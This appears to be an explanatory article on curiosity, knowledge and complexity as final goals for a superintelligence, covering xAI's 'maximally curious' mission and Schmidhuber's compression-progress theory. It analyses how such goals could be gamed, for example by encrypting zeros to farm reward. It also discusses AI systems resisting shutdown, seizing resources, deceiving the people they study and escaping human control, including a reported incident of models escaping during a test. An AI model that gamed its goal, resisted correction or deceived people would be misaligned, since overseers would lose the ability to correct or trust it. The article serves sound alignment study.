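# Curiosity, knowledge and complexity as final goals for a superintelligence

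## What does it mean to make curiosity, knowledge or complexity an AI's final goal?

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Most proposals for what goal to give one aim it at human welfare or at obeying human instructions. A smaller group would have it pursue understanding, information or complexity for its own sake, in the hope that human welfare follows. The best-known example is the "maximally curious" AI that Elon Musk said in 2023 his company xAI planned to build. The most developed theory comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who measures curiosity by compression progress, the number of bits a learner saves when it finds a shorter description of data it already holds.

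### Final goals, means and maximizers

A final goal, or terminal goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with another goal. Learning is an instrumental goal for someone who studies statistics to get a job, and they will probably stop once they have the job. It is a final goal for a retiree who studies statistics despite having no use for it. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) describes final goals as an agent's reason for being, which shapes everything else the agent does.

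An artificial agent's final goals could be much stranger than a person's. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines AIs whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the decimals of pi, or maximize the number of paperclips. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Greater intelligence makes an agent better at reaching its goal but doesn't necessarily change that goal.

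Bostrom grants that designers might, with deliberate effort, build a superintelligence that values scientific curiosity. But he warns that we can't assume a sufficiently intelligent machine will develop curiosity by itself.

A maximizer is an agent that picks whatever action it expects to score highest on its goal. People rarely behave like this, since they usually have many goals and settle for enough of each. A maximizer has no such stopping point, even when its goal seems to include one. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still raise the probability that it counted correctly, so if it has no better use for its effort, it keeps testing and gathers more resources for further tests. Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued similarly that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, copy itself onto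 other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. A goal of learning would not obviously prevent this behavior, because telescopes, laboratories and computers all take matter and energy, and a maximizer of knowledge would always have a use for more of them.

Almost any capable agent will seek some knowledge, whatever its final goal. The standard measure of a piece of information's value is how much better the agent expects to do with it than without it. Suppose a paperclip maximizer can mine one of two deposits. Deposit A will certainly yield 600 paperclips, while deposit B is equally likely to yield 1,000 or none. Without more information, the agent should mine A, because B yields only 500 on average. If it can survey B first, then half the time it will mine B for 1,000 and otherwise it will mine A for 600, which averages 800. The survey is therefore worth 200 paperclips,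 and the agent will give up as many as 200 to get it.

Bostrom points out that information has zero value in this model if it never affects a decision, so such an agent has no reason to seek it. If the age of the rock in deposit B has no bearing on where to dig, a paperclip maximizer will not give up one paperclip to learn it. It may even prefer to know less, because acquiring and storing knowledge takes resources and it can sometimes rely on a trustworthy adviser instead. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, cements itself there and digests part of its own brain.

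Bostrom notes in a footnote that the model assumes knowledge has no final value. Making knowledge a final goal drops that assumption, so knowing the age of the rock has value even if nobody ever digs.

This distinction also affects what we can conclude from watching an AI explore. An AI that runs experiments all day may value curiosity as an end, or it may want the results for some other goal. The essay *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* argues that learning sometimes requires a mind to behave as curiosity makes humans behave, but the mind need not care about curiosity as an end. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that intelligence implies a love of novelty. Anyone who wants an AI to value knowledge as an end will have to give it that goal deliberately.

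### Three targets that people run together

Curiosity, knowledge and complexity are different goals, though people slide between them in conversation. In February 2026 Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that xAI's mission was to understand the universe, that an AI with this mission would have to be curious about everything in the universe, and that this meant seeking to "maximize the scope and scale of consciousness". Curiosity is a process, so an agent with that goal is scored on how fast it is learning. Knowledge, or understanding, is a state of a mind, so the agent scores well if it has a true and detailed picture of things, no matter when it acquired that picture. Complexity, or variety, is a state of the world. A rainforest is complex whether or not anyone has studied it, and the wide range of conscious beings that Musk seems to have in mind would be a special case of complexity.

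To see how much these goals differ, suppose a superintelligence has spent a thousand years on a planet with oceans, forests and animals. It has recorded every organism and can predict whatever will happen there next.

A curiosity maximizer learns nothing more from watching this planet, because it can already predict what the planet will do if left undisturbed. It can move on to another planet, or it can change this one in ways whose results it can't yet predict, such as removing the top predators or melting the ice caps. It has no reason to preserve the planet as it is.

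An AI that maximizes knowledge has a reason to protect its records, but what it does with the planet depends on how its knowledge is scored. If the score is the number of facts it holds, it can do without the planet once its records are safe. If the score is the share of current facts it knows, it has a reason to stop the planet from changing, since any change it fails to record lowers the score. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander describes an easier way to get the same score. An AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system might empty the solar system, because it could then be certain of every fact about it.

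An AI that maximizes complexity compares the planet as it is with everything else it could make from the same atoms, without consulting any records. It keeps the forests if no other arrangement scores higher on the chosen measure of complexity, and otherwise it rebuilds the planet.

The example also shows that the word "interesting", on which Musk's argument relies heavily, is ambiguous. For a curious agent, something is interesting to the extent that the agent can still learn from it. Interest therefore depends on the agent and falls as the agent learns. The explored planet is no longer interesting to the agent, even though it is as complex as it was a thousand years earlier.

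### Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity on three strings

Each of these goals must be expressed as a number that an optimizer can increase. Most attempts start from one of two measures of information, Shannon information or Kolmogorov complexity, both counted in bits. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) compares them.

Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures how unpredictable a source is. If a source produces outcome x with probability p(x), its entropy is

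H = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x)).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits per toss because its outcome is easier to predict, and a coin with two heads has zero. The entropies of independent tosses add up, so a million fair tosses have a total entropy of a million bits.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it and then halts. It is defined for a single object without using probabilities, whereas Shannon entropy describes a source. A source that can send only one of two novels has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however long and intricate the novels are, but the Kolmogorov complexity of each novel can be much higher. Andrei Kolmogorov, quoted by Grünwald and Vitányi, thought Shannon's measure suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but could not see how to apply it to the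 information in a novel.

Take three strings, each a million bits long. The first is all zeros. The second records a million tosses of a fair coin. The third is text from library books, stored at the usual 8 bits per character, so it has 125,000 characters, or roughly 20,000 words.

| String of a million bits | Entropy of a source that produces such strings | Kolmogorov complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
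| All zeros | 0 bits | about 20 bits, plus a constant |
| Coin flips | 1,000,000 bits | almost certainly about 1,000,000 bits |
| Library text | about 125,000 bits, perhaps fewer | somewhere in between |

A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. The program needs only the number one million, which takes about 20 bits, and a few fixed instructions. The length of those instructions depends on the programming language, but Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, explain that switching languages changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant, which does not grow with the string's length.

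The shortest program for the coin flips is usually one that contains the whole string and prints it. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of this length but far fewer programs that are much shorter than that, so most strings have no such program. The chance that a million tosses produce a string that some program shortens by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. The first million bits of pi also look random, but a short program can print them.

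Library text falls between the two because English is partly predictable. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual estimate of about 1 bit per letter, compared with 4.8 bits if the 26 letters and the space came in random order. Shannon reached this estimate by having people guess the next letter of a text, and later work with language models, which make similar predictions, confirmed it. At 1 bit per character, the library string comes to 125,000 bits, an eighth of its stored length.

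That figure may still be too high. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, fed text from the web to four language models and found that the number of bits needed per character kept falling as the preceding text grew longer, up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. But Kolmogorov complexity also counts the knowledge of English that a program needs to print the library text, and the models in these studies are far larger than a million bits. For a string this short, the shortest program is therefore probably longer than an eighth of a million bits. For a whole library, the knowledge of English would be only a tiny part of the program's length.

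No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, as Grünwald and Vitányi explain. One can keep finding shorter programs for a text without ever being sure that the latest is near the shortest. In practice, people compress the text with an ordinary program such as gzip and use the length of the compressed file instead.

Both measures rank the coin flips highest and the library well below them, so an AI that maximized either quantity over the contents of a hard disk would overwrite the library with noise. This is an unforeseen maximum, an outcome that scores highest on a stated goal but that the goal's author did not imagine and would not want. Alexander raises the same worry about people, who may be more complex than moon rocks but are less complex than random noise. The problem is familiar enough that Kolmogorov complexity is also called "random complexity", as *Organized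 Complexity* (2016) notes, and theorists have proposed other measures meant to reward structure over noise. The goals of curiosity and knowledge use the same tools to score changes in the learner, such as compression progress or information gain (how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true), so their highest-scoring outcomes need not be noise.

### Why the idea appeals

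These goals appeal to Musk partly because they avoid a political choice. He said in 2023 that anyone who tries to program morality into an AI has "to ask whose morality". Alexander thinks the plan would fail, but he shares this concern. He worries that an AI with exactly the values of one group at one moment might end moral progress permanently, and he would not want to preserve the outlook of San Francisco professionals in 2023 even if he agreed with it. But he also replies that Musk is still choosing the AI's goal, indirectly and in a way he could not reverse later. That seems right, since ranking knowledge above happiness or freedom is also a moral judgement, and many people would reject it. Still, the proposal requires its designers to make only one such judgement, while a full moral code would require thousands.

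A formal measure of complexity is easier to write down as a goal than curiosity in the everyday sense. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, like counting sand, than one with human-like values, and Kolmogorov complexity can be defined in a sentence. But everyday curiosity is selective. A person may badly want to know why the neighbours are divorcing and have no wish to know how many leaves are on their hedge. A designer who wanted an AI to share that sense of what is worth knowing would have to spell out a great many human preferences, and would lose the advantage of a short definition.

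The remaining attraction of these goals is that, unlike counting sand or making paperclips, they give an agent at least some reason to want a world with a lot in it. A paperclip maximizer has no use for a forest or a city except as material. Musk makes a version of this argument when he says Earth is "vastly more interesting than Mars". Most people would agree with him in the everyday sense of "interesting", but whether a superintelligence would agree depends on the definition it was given. A definition short enough to write down loses the everyday meaning that made the comparison with Mars convincing.

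## What has xAI said about a maximally curious AI?

Musk has described the goal in a live talk, several long interviews and a stock-market filing. He used everyday words and gave no measure that an optimizer could use. His wording has changed enough since 2023 that some later statements describe a different goal from the first.

### The launch in July 2023

Musk introduced xAI on 14 July 2023 in a live audio talk on Twitter Spaces. Shin reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (2023) that the company planned to build an AI at least as smart as a human and have it try to understand the universe. Musk said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He guessed that all the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids combined were less interesting than people, so he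 expected a maximally curious AI to be "pro-humanity".

Under this plan, the AI's designers make it curious but don't tell it to care about people. Musk predicts that a curious AI will keep people around because they are worth watching. If he is wrong, xAI could succeed completely in making the AI curious and still fail to protect anyone.

Musk preferred making an AI curious to programming morality into it directly. Besides the problem of whose morality to choose, he worried about what he called "morality inversion". In remarks that Scott Alexander quotes, he illustrates this with two Nintendo characters, saying that anyone who programs the good-natured Luigi also gets his nasty double, Waluigi. The thought seems to be that an AI needs a detailed picture of good conduct in order to follow it, and reversing that picture gives a detailed guide to bad conduct. A bug or a hostile user might be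 enough to cause the reversal. Curiosity has some advantage here, because the reverse of a curious AI is presumably one that avoids learning, which sounds less dangerous than the reverse of a benevolent one. But even without a reversal, an AI that is curious in exactly the way its designers specified could still harm people.

Musk also had a competitive motive. Hagy (2023), in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*, quotes him saying that human-level AI looked likely to happen anyway, so he could be either "a spectator or a participant". He also said he didn't want one company to dominate the field.

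Musk cared about humanity's survival before he founded xAI. He says that Google co-founder Larry Page once accused him of discriminating by species because he wanted humanity to survive the arrival of superior machines. According to Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026), Musk gives that quarrel as his reason for creating OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Musk therefore seems to value humanity's survival for its own sake, and a curious AI as a means to it. The AI, however, would want to learn for its own sake, and would want humans to survive only so far as that helped it learn.

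Mollman (2024), in *Elon Musk says his religion is ‘one of curiosity’*, reports that Musk gave this religion as the reason he believes "we need more humans" in space. This is weak evidence that a curious AI would also want more people, because Musk already cares about people. A mind with only curiosity might not reach the same conclusion.

### The chain Musk gave in February 2026

Musk gave a longer version of the argument in February 2026, when Patel interviewed him together with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, who also released the conversation on his own podcast, Cheeky Pint. Patel said that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans seemed to him to be separate aims. Musk replied that the first contains the others. Put in order, his reasoning runs like this:

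1. The mission is to understand the universe.
2. Understanding has two preconditions: "You have to be curious and you have to exist."
3. It also takes intelligence and, Musk thinks, consciousness. So anyone with this mission should want more intelligence in the universe, and should want it to last.
4. There are different types of intelligence, so the aim should be more kinds of mind as well as more minds. Musk calls these "scope" and "scale".
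5. Humanity is part of the universe, and an AI that is curious about the universe will want to know where humanity is going. It will therefore want humanity to continue and to expand.

Musk supports the last step by arguing that an AI would lose more than it gained by getting rid of humanity. The freed material would allow only a tiny increase in the number of robots or solar cells, and many of those robots would be copies of one another. The AI would lose the information associated with humanity and would never see how humans might have developed. Patel doubted that humans are the most interesting thing an AI could make out of Earth's atoms, and much of the dispute about Musk's plan is over whether that doubt is justified.

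In steps 2 to 4 of the chain, minds are useful to an AI because they do the understanding. Step 5 instead treats humans as something to be understood, like a coral reef. Musk expects that human intelligence will eventually be less than 1% of the total, so humans would contribute little to understanding. The two remaining reasons to keep them are that they are an unusual kind of mind and that they are worth studying.

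Musk is also unclear about whose understanding counts. If the AI's goal is its own understanding of the universe, it needs to keep existing, stay curious and get as much computing power as it can. It has no obvious need for other minds, except as assistants or things to study. Step 3 makes sense as more than self-improvement if the AI wants many minds to understand the universe, but that is a different goal, and Musk switches to it without saying so.

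Musk doesn't rely on the chain alone. He says he will tell Grok, xAI's family of AI models, "that's your daddy. Don't forget to expand human consciousness." If concern for humanity followed from the mission, this instruction would be unnecessary. It reads like a second goal that he wants to add in case the first is not enough.

Later in the interview, Musk suggested that if people are living in a simulation, whoever runs it will switch off boring simulations, so the ones that survive will be interesting. He was partly joking, but the argument has the same structure as his case for a curious AI, since in both humans stay alive because they interest a more powerful observer. In this version, he also said that the observer shuts down worlds that stop being interesting.

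### What Musk concedes

Musk conceded to Patel that it would be foolish to assume humans could keep control of machines with a million times their combined intelligence. He said humans can only try to give those machines the right values beforehand. The closest example he could name of a good outcome was the future in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where humans live comfortably among machines far more capable than they are.

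He also conceded that the AI might not have the goal at all. "I'm not saying the AI will necessarily adhere to its mission", he told Patel, and he described his claims about Grok as probabilities. He argued that trying to give an AI this mission is better than not trying, and called the mission "the best thing I can think of" as a goal likely to give humanity a great future.

People who kept control of an AI could notice that it had picked up the wrong goal and correct it. If Musk is right that they will lose control, they have to get the goal right before that happens, and he doesn't claim to know that xAI will. He said that xAI was building tools to trace an AI's mistakes and attempted deceptions back to their origin in training, and he praised the AI company Anthropic's work on the same problem. Such tools would help only if they worked well enough while people could still act on the results.

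### What SpaceX wrote for its investors

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI effective 2 February 2026 and then prepared to sell its shares to the public. By 20 May, Lichtenberg (2026) had reported in *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* that SpaceX's mission was to make life multiplanetary and understand the "true nature of the universe".

SpaceX gives its official mission in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 3 June. The company says it exists to build the technology for settling other planets, understanding "the true nature of the universe" and carrying "the light of consciousness" to the stars. The second aim is xAI's old mission. The third resembles what Musk told Patel about spreading consciousness, but SpaceX lists it separately and doesn't derive it from the aim of understanding the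 universe.

SpaceX calls Grok a truth-seeking model and defines truth seeking as the "active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality", based on evidence, logic, data and reasoning from first principles. Neither the mission statement nor this definition mentions curiosity.

In the filing, SpaceX also describes Grok as part of a mission to advance "humanity's understanding of the universe", and says that Musk's own mission is to "enable humanity to understand the universe". In the 2023 version, the AI itself tried to understand the universe and humans were among the things it found interesting, whereas here the AI helps humans understand it. This is a different goal from maximal curiosity, and it doesn't rely on Musk's argument that people are more interesting than rocks. It sounds safer, since an AI that wants humans to understand the universe needs humans.

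It would be a mistake to read too much into this, because a prospectus is meant to tell investors about a company's business and risks, not to set out a theory of AI safety. SpaceX's prospectus summary for small European investors, dated 5 June, uses the phrase "truth-seeking AI model" to describe a product, which it lists among the company's core strengths along with its launch services and satellites. Musk himself had not dropped curiosity, and he recommended it again the following month.

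### Control and slowing down, July to December 2026

In July 2026 Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist* that it would be "an exercise in vanity" to think that he would control an AI vastly smarter than himself, according to a machine transcript on Cockatoo, a transcription website. He said people should instead try to make sure that the AI has good values, cares about humanity and wants people to be happy. He then said that maximal truth-seeking and maximal curiosity matter most for safety, and that he thinks an AI with both will foster humanity.

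Making an AI curious and making it want people to be happy are separate proposals. An AI that wanted people to be happy would have a reason to look after them even if it found them dull, but an AI that was only curious would not. Musk presents curiosity as the way to get an AI that cares about people, but if designers knew how to make an AI care about people directly, they would not need to rely on curiosity.

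He also told Minton Beddoes that AI's momentum was unstoppable, according to SmokingJoe's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a forum user's summary of the interview. Musk doubted that humans would still be in control in ten years and accepted some risk of catastrophe, which he had earlier put at 10–20%. He proposed that competing companies examine each other's most advanced models for a week or two before release. He expected rivals to keep each other honest and thought their findings would show when governments needed to step in. A check that short would not slow the field much.

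Musk gave the interview the day before OpenAI revealed that some of its most advanced models had escaped human control during a security test and hacked a start-up, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026).

Musk repeated much of this in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, recorded on 6 August and aired on 20 October. Isaacson asked how he could have called for a worldwide pause on large training runs and then built a large model himself. In the translated extracts in Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), Musk answers that the danger is still real but no individual can halt the race, so he would rather take part and try to steer it. He had made the same argument at xAI's launch three years earlier.

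He compared humans trying to control a superintelligence to chimpanzees trying to give orders to people. HK01's *馬斯克料超級AI難受控 智慧達人類百萬倍 如黑猩猩難指揮人類*, a Hong Kong report on the interview, adds that he thought a superintelligence might have little interest in ruling humans, just as people mostly leave chimpanzees in the forest alone. He also said that an AI curious about life and the universe might prefer to see humanity keep developing and settle other planets. In February he had made the stronger claim to Patel that it *would* want this, though the difference may come from the translation.

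In an interview that the magazine *Tablet* released on 1 December, Musk gave another reason for keeping humans. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* reports that he questioned whether digital superintelligence would be resilient enough to stay reliable, and suggested that humans, who cope well with conditions on Earth, could serve as a safeguard if it failed. This reason could apply even to an AI that didn't find humans interesting. A paperclip maximizer, for example, might keep a few people as a backup if it couldn't find a more resilient one.

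In the same interview, Musk said that people should care about the American values of freedom of thought and action and "try to imbue AI with those values". Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) quotes him as adding that "those values are not worldwide". In 2023 he had argued for curiosity partly by saying that nobody could say whose morality to program, but three years later he was willing to say. He may think that an AI can be maximally curious and also value freedom, but then curiosity is no longer its only final goal, and he has given up the advantage of not having to choose whose values to program.

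### Curiosity, truth-seeking, honesty and a company's mission

Musk uses several ideas almost interchangeably, and they make very different demands on an AI.

Truth-seeking concerns how an agent forms its beliefs. Musk argues for it on practical grounds, saying that an engineer who is wrong about the physics will build a rocket that blows up. That is a good argument, but it applies to nearly every goal, including making paperclips. Truth-seeking also doesn't determine which subjects an AI investigates. An AI could be perfectly rigorous in counting the leaves on one hedge and have no curiosity about anything else.

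An agent speaks honestly when it says what it believes. Musk wants Grok to say things that are "correct, not politically correct", and he warns that forcing an AI to lie, or to hold contradictory axioms, could drive it insane. His example, which he gave to both Patel and Isaacson, is HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had orders to take the astronauts to an alien monolith without letting them learn what it was, and it concluded that it should deliver them dead. HAL couldn't reconcile its two orders, and more curiosity would not have helped.

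An agent can be honest without being curious, and vice versa. An AI could answer every question truthfully and have no wish to learn more. Psychologists sometimes mislead the volunteers in an experiment because people behave differently when they know what it is about. A superintelligence curious about human behaviour would have the same reason to deceive the people it studied, and would be far better at it.

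Some early criticism of xAI was about what an AI tells people. Critics objected that truth is hard to determine, and Hagy cites the observation that Google returns different answers to why the sky is blue and why it is white. This is a problem for a company that sells a chatbot as truth-seeking, but it has little bearing on what a superintelligence would want.

A company's mission can differ from the goal of its AI. SpaceX could pursue its mission with an AI whose only goal was to follow its researchers' instructions. Musk passes over this difference when he says that the future will be very good to the degree that Grok "adheres to that mission statement". xAI wrote the statement about itself, and Grok will share the aim only if training instills it, which is a separate problem. A mission is also much easier to change. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82% of the votes after the share sale,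 so he could probably have the mission rewritten, whereas nobody could count on rewriting the final goal of a superintelligence that had escaped human control.

Curiosity is the only one of the four that Musk clearly presents as something for the AI to want for its own sake, and he has given two versions of it. In 2023 he wanted the AI to be maximally curious, which makes learning itself the goal. In the chain of February 2026, curiosity is a precondition of understanding, so understanding is the terminal goal and curiosity is instrumental. An AI that wanted only understanding could be content on a planet it had fully explored, but one that wanted to keep learning would still need something new to learn.

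## How does compression progress turn curiosity into a number?

Musk gave no way to measure curiosity, but Schmidhuber has been working on one since 1990. His measure is compression progress, the number of bits an agent saves by finding a shorter description of what it has already observed.

### Store, compress, reward

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, builds a curious agent in four steps:

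1. The agent stores everything it senses and does, and deletes none of it.
2. It spends part of its computing time looking for shorter descriptions of this history.
3. Whenever it finds one, it receives an intrinsic reward in proportion to the number of bits saved.
4. A separate part of the agent, the controller, learns which actions lead to the most reward over time and takes them.

He thinks the storage is realistic even for a person. A lifetime is rarely much longer than 3 billion seconds, and he estimates that half of the brain's synapses could hold about 100,000 bits for each of those seconds, comparable to a film of reasonable resolution.

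His standard example of progress is the law of gravity. Someone who has recorded thousands of falling objects can replace most of the record with Newton's short formula and a list of small deviations from it. Einstein's theory explained some of those deviations and shortened the record again.

The formula for the reward is

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h),

where h is the whole history so far, p_old is the agent's compressor before it learned something, p_new is the compressor afterwards, and C is the number of bits the history takes up.

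Suppose an agent has watched a lamp for 10,000 seconds and recorded each second whether it was on. If the agent has noticed only that the lamp is on a tenth of the time, it needs about 0.47 bits per second to store the record, or 4,700 bits in total. Then it notices that the lamp comes on exactly every tenth second. A program that states this rule might take 200 bits, so the agent's reward for the discovery is the roughly 4,500 bits it saves. The agent gets no further reward if the lamp keeps blinking the same way for another year.

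Both compressors have to describe the same history. Otherwise each new observation would make the history longer and count against the agent, which could avoid the loss by observing nothing new. The subtraction also stops the agent from gaining by forgetting the lamp's rule and relearning it, since forgetting loses 4,500 bits and relearning only recovers the same 4,500.

Adding up the rewards over an agent's life gives a simple total:

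total progress = bits that the observations needed when they arrived − bits that the whole history needs at the end.

Schmidhuber gives two examples of boring data, and both score zero. An agent in a dark room needs almost no bits to encode what it sees, so it has almost none to save. An agent in front of a screen of white noise needs a great many bits, and it needs just as many after it has tried to learn. The highest scores come from data that look random at first and later turn out to be simple.

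### Beauty and interestingness

Schmidhuber uses the same quantities to define beauty and interestingness. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (2010), the beauty of some data D to an observer O at time t is the negative of the number of bits that O then needs to describe D. The fewer bits the data need, the more beautiful they are. Interestingness is the first derivative of beauty:

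I(D, O(t)) = ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t.

Something is interesting while its description is getting shorter, and the faster the description shrinks, the more interesting the thing is. A superintelligence would have no interest in a planet it had explored completely, though it would find the planet about as beautiful as it ever could.

The definition explains some familiar facts about taste. Schmidhuber points out that people don't want to hear a song they have just played ten times, or one so strange that they can find no order in its rhythm and harmony. They want a song that is unfamiliar but learnable. What is learnable depends on the listener, and he suggests that people with some training in Schönberg's twelve-tone music enjoy it more because they can find its patterns. When he learned to juggle as an adult, he noticed himself grinning in the mirror whenever he improved. His daughter grinned the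 same way when she first stood up.

These examples suggest that people enjoy making progress, but they don't show that the enjoyment is proportional to the bits saved. Schmidhuber proposed psychological experiments to test whether the reward is strongest when predictions are improving fastest.

### Red boxes, blue boxes and the noisy TV

Schmidhuber's simplest example is a world of red and blue boxes. Each red box holds a new, easily learned geometric pattern, and each blue box holds a white noise generator. A progress-seeking agent only has to learn to open the next unopened red box.

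An agent that sought surprise would do the opposite. Suppose the agent looks into each box ten times. The pattern takes 1,000 bits to record at first and 100 once the agent has learned it, while the noise takes 1,000 bits every time.

| | Total surprise over ten looks | Total progress over ten looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red box | about 1,000 bits, nearly all at the first look | 900 bits |
| Blue box | 10,000 bits | 0 bits |

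Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, were rewarded in proportion to the errors of a network that predicted what they would sense next. This optimistically assumed that a predictor with large errors would improve. He realized that such an agent may stay wherever the predictor's errors remain high, because the data are random or the pattern is too hard for it to learn. In 1991 he rewarded improvements in the predictor instead. In one version, a second network learned to predict how much the first would change. Noise changed the first network from moment to moment but had little effect in the long run, and the second network could learn this.

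The flaw, now called the noisy-TV problem, returned when researchers revived prediction error as a reward for larger neural networks. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts how Pathak and colleagues tried to avoid it in 2017 by counting prediction errors only on the features of a scene that the agent's actions could affect. Static on a screen across the room would then no longer earn a reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and colleagues put a noisy TV in the agent's environment and gave the agent a remote control. The agent could now cause unpredictable changes whenever it pressed the button, so this method no longer screened out the noise, and this kind of curiosity proved vulnerable too.

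An agent rewarded for compression progress should press the button a few times, find that it can't compress its record of the static any further, and leave. It cannot be certain that the static is random, because no program can find the shortest description of every string. Schmidhuber's agent gives up on data that have resisted compression so far, or that would take more effort to compress than other data. This is sensible, but the agent will treat data with a well-hidden pattern as noise until something reveals the pattern.

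### The 2009 talk and Yudkowsky's objection

Schmidhuber presented the theory on 3 October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine that blogged the talk live, reports that he described people as machines that store a lifetime of sensory data and get better at compressing it. His example of boredom was the dark room. His example of art was caricature, and he claimed that one artist could capture Barack Obama's face in five lines. The blogger found this thought-provoking but doubted that creativity is mainly a matter of stripping things down, since people who love a Jackson Pollock painting love the painting, even if a short equation for fractals underlies it.

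Eliezer Yudkowsky was in the audience. He recalled the occasion in a 2016 talk at Stanford, which his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published as *AI Alignment*. By his account, Schmidhuber said that the only goal an AI needs is to compress environmental data, because both science and art increase this compression. Yudkowsky replied from the floor that a machine could increase it far more by encrypting streams of ones and zeros and then showing the agent the key.

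*Unforeseen maximum*, a page on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky published much of his work on AI alignment, goes further and describes Schmidhuber as proposing "the best and most moral utility function for an AI". Schmidhuber may not have claimed so much, since The New Atlantis describes a talk about human intelligence and mentions no proposal for an AI's only goal. The 2008 paper treats curiosity mostly as a means. Schmidhuber adds the curiosity reward to an external reward for solving problems, and he recommends building curiosity in because it helps an agent with limited computing power when external rewards are rare. He says he is ignoring the possibility that curiosity might be harmful and "kill the cat". But he also analyses a purely curious agent with no external reward, and Yudkowsky's objection applies to that agent regardless of who proposes to build it.

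### A million encrypted zeros

Suppose a device picks a random 256-bit key. A cipher stretches the key into a million bits that look like coin flips. The device uses these bits to encrypt a million zeros and shows the agent the result.

There are about 10^77 possible keys, far too many for even a superintelligence to try. Without the key, the agent can find no pattern in the data and has to store all million bits. The device then reveals the key, which adds 256 bits to the history, so the old description takes 1,000,256 bits. The new description needs only the key, about 20 bits to record the length of the data, and the program for the cipher. That program might take several thousand bits, but the agent stores it only once, so from the second round on it makes about 999,980 bits of progress with each new key.

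An agent that already knows English would make much less compression progress by reading. It can compress a million bits of library text to about 125,000 bits when the text arrives, and to little less afterwards. Even if it could later compress the text to nothing, it would make only an eighth of the progress it makes from one round of encrypted zeros.

Encrypted zeros are nearly the best possible data for this goal. An agent can always store raw data at one bit for each bit it receives, so compression can never save more than one bit per bit received. If each key encrypts a million zeros, the agent saves all but about 0.03% of that maximum. From then on, a maximizer could raise its score only by taking in data faster, with more devices, wider sensors and more storage.

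Arbital uses the device as its main example of an unforeseen maximum. Art and science scored highest among the options Schmidhuber considered, but the AI would search a larger set, which includes the device.

Arbital suggests that people miss such options because they look for good ways to achieve a goal, and nobody would want to encrypt zeros. Testing might not reveal the problem either, because a weak AI that couldn't think of or build the device might really spend its time on art and science.

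The computer scientist Moshe Looks made the same objection in 2010, crediting it to Steve Rayhawk. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, he replaces the cipher with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. The agent stores the sequence, looks up the seed, and can then replace the stored sequence with the seed and the generator. With a longer seed and sequence, the agent can make as much progress as it likes, though Looks remarks that most people would find this very uninteresting.

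### Charging for computation

Looks noticed that his objection depends on how the agent scores a description. The objection fails if only length matters and the agent has unlimited time to run programs. The agent can then describe the encrypted zeros with a short program that tries every key until one reproduces the first few hundred bits. This program is impractically slow but hardly longer than the key itself, so the agent's description barely gets shorter when the device reveals the key.

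Schmidhuber also proposed a measure that takes time into account, equal to the length of the program plus the logarithm of its running time. Doubling the running time therefore adds one bit. For the million zeros, the search program comes to about 520 bits, with 256 for stored data and about 264 for the time it takes to try the keys. With the key, the total falls to about 280 bits, so the agent gains roughly 240 bits instead of nearly a million. Looks calculates an even smaller gain of about log n bits for a seed of n bits, or 8 bits for n = 256, because his sequences are so long that writing them out takes almost as long as searching for the seed.

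A maximizer could get around this defence by using longer keys. Suppose the device takes a random key of a million bits and scrambles it by a rule that is easy to run but practically impossible to reverse. It shows the agent the scrambled version and then the key. Until the agent sees how the two are related, it has to store both, which takes two million bits. Afterwards, it can store only the key and recompute the scrambled version, which saves a million bits. Searching for the key instead would save nothing, because the penalty for trying 2^1,000,000 keys is also a million bits. The agent therefore gains half a bit for every bit it receives, which is far more than it could expect from most science.

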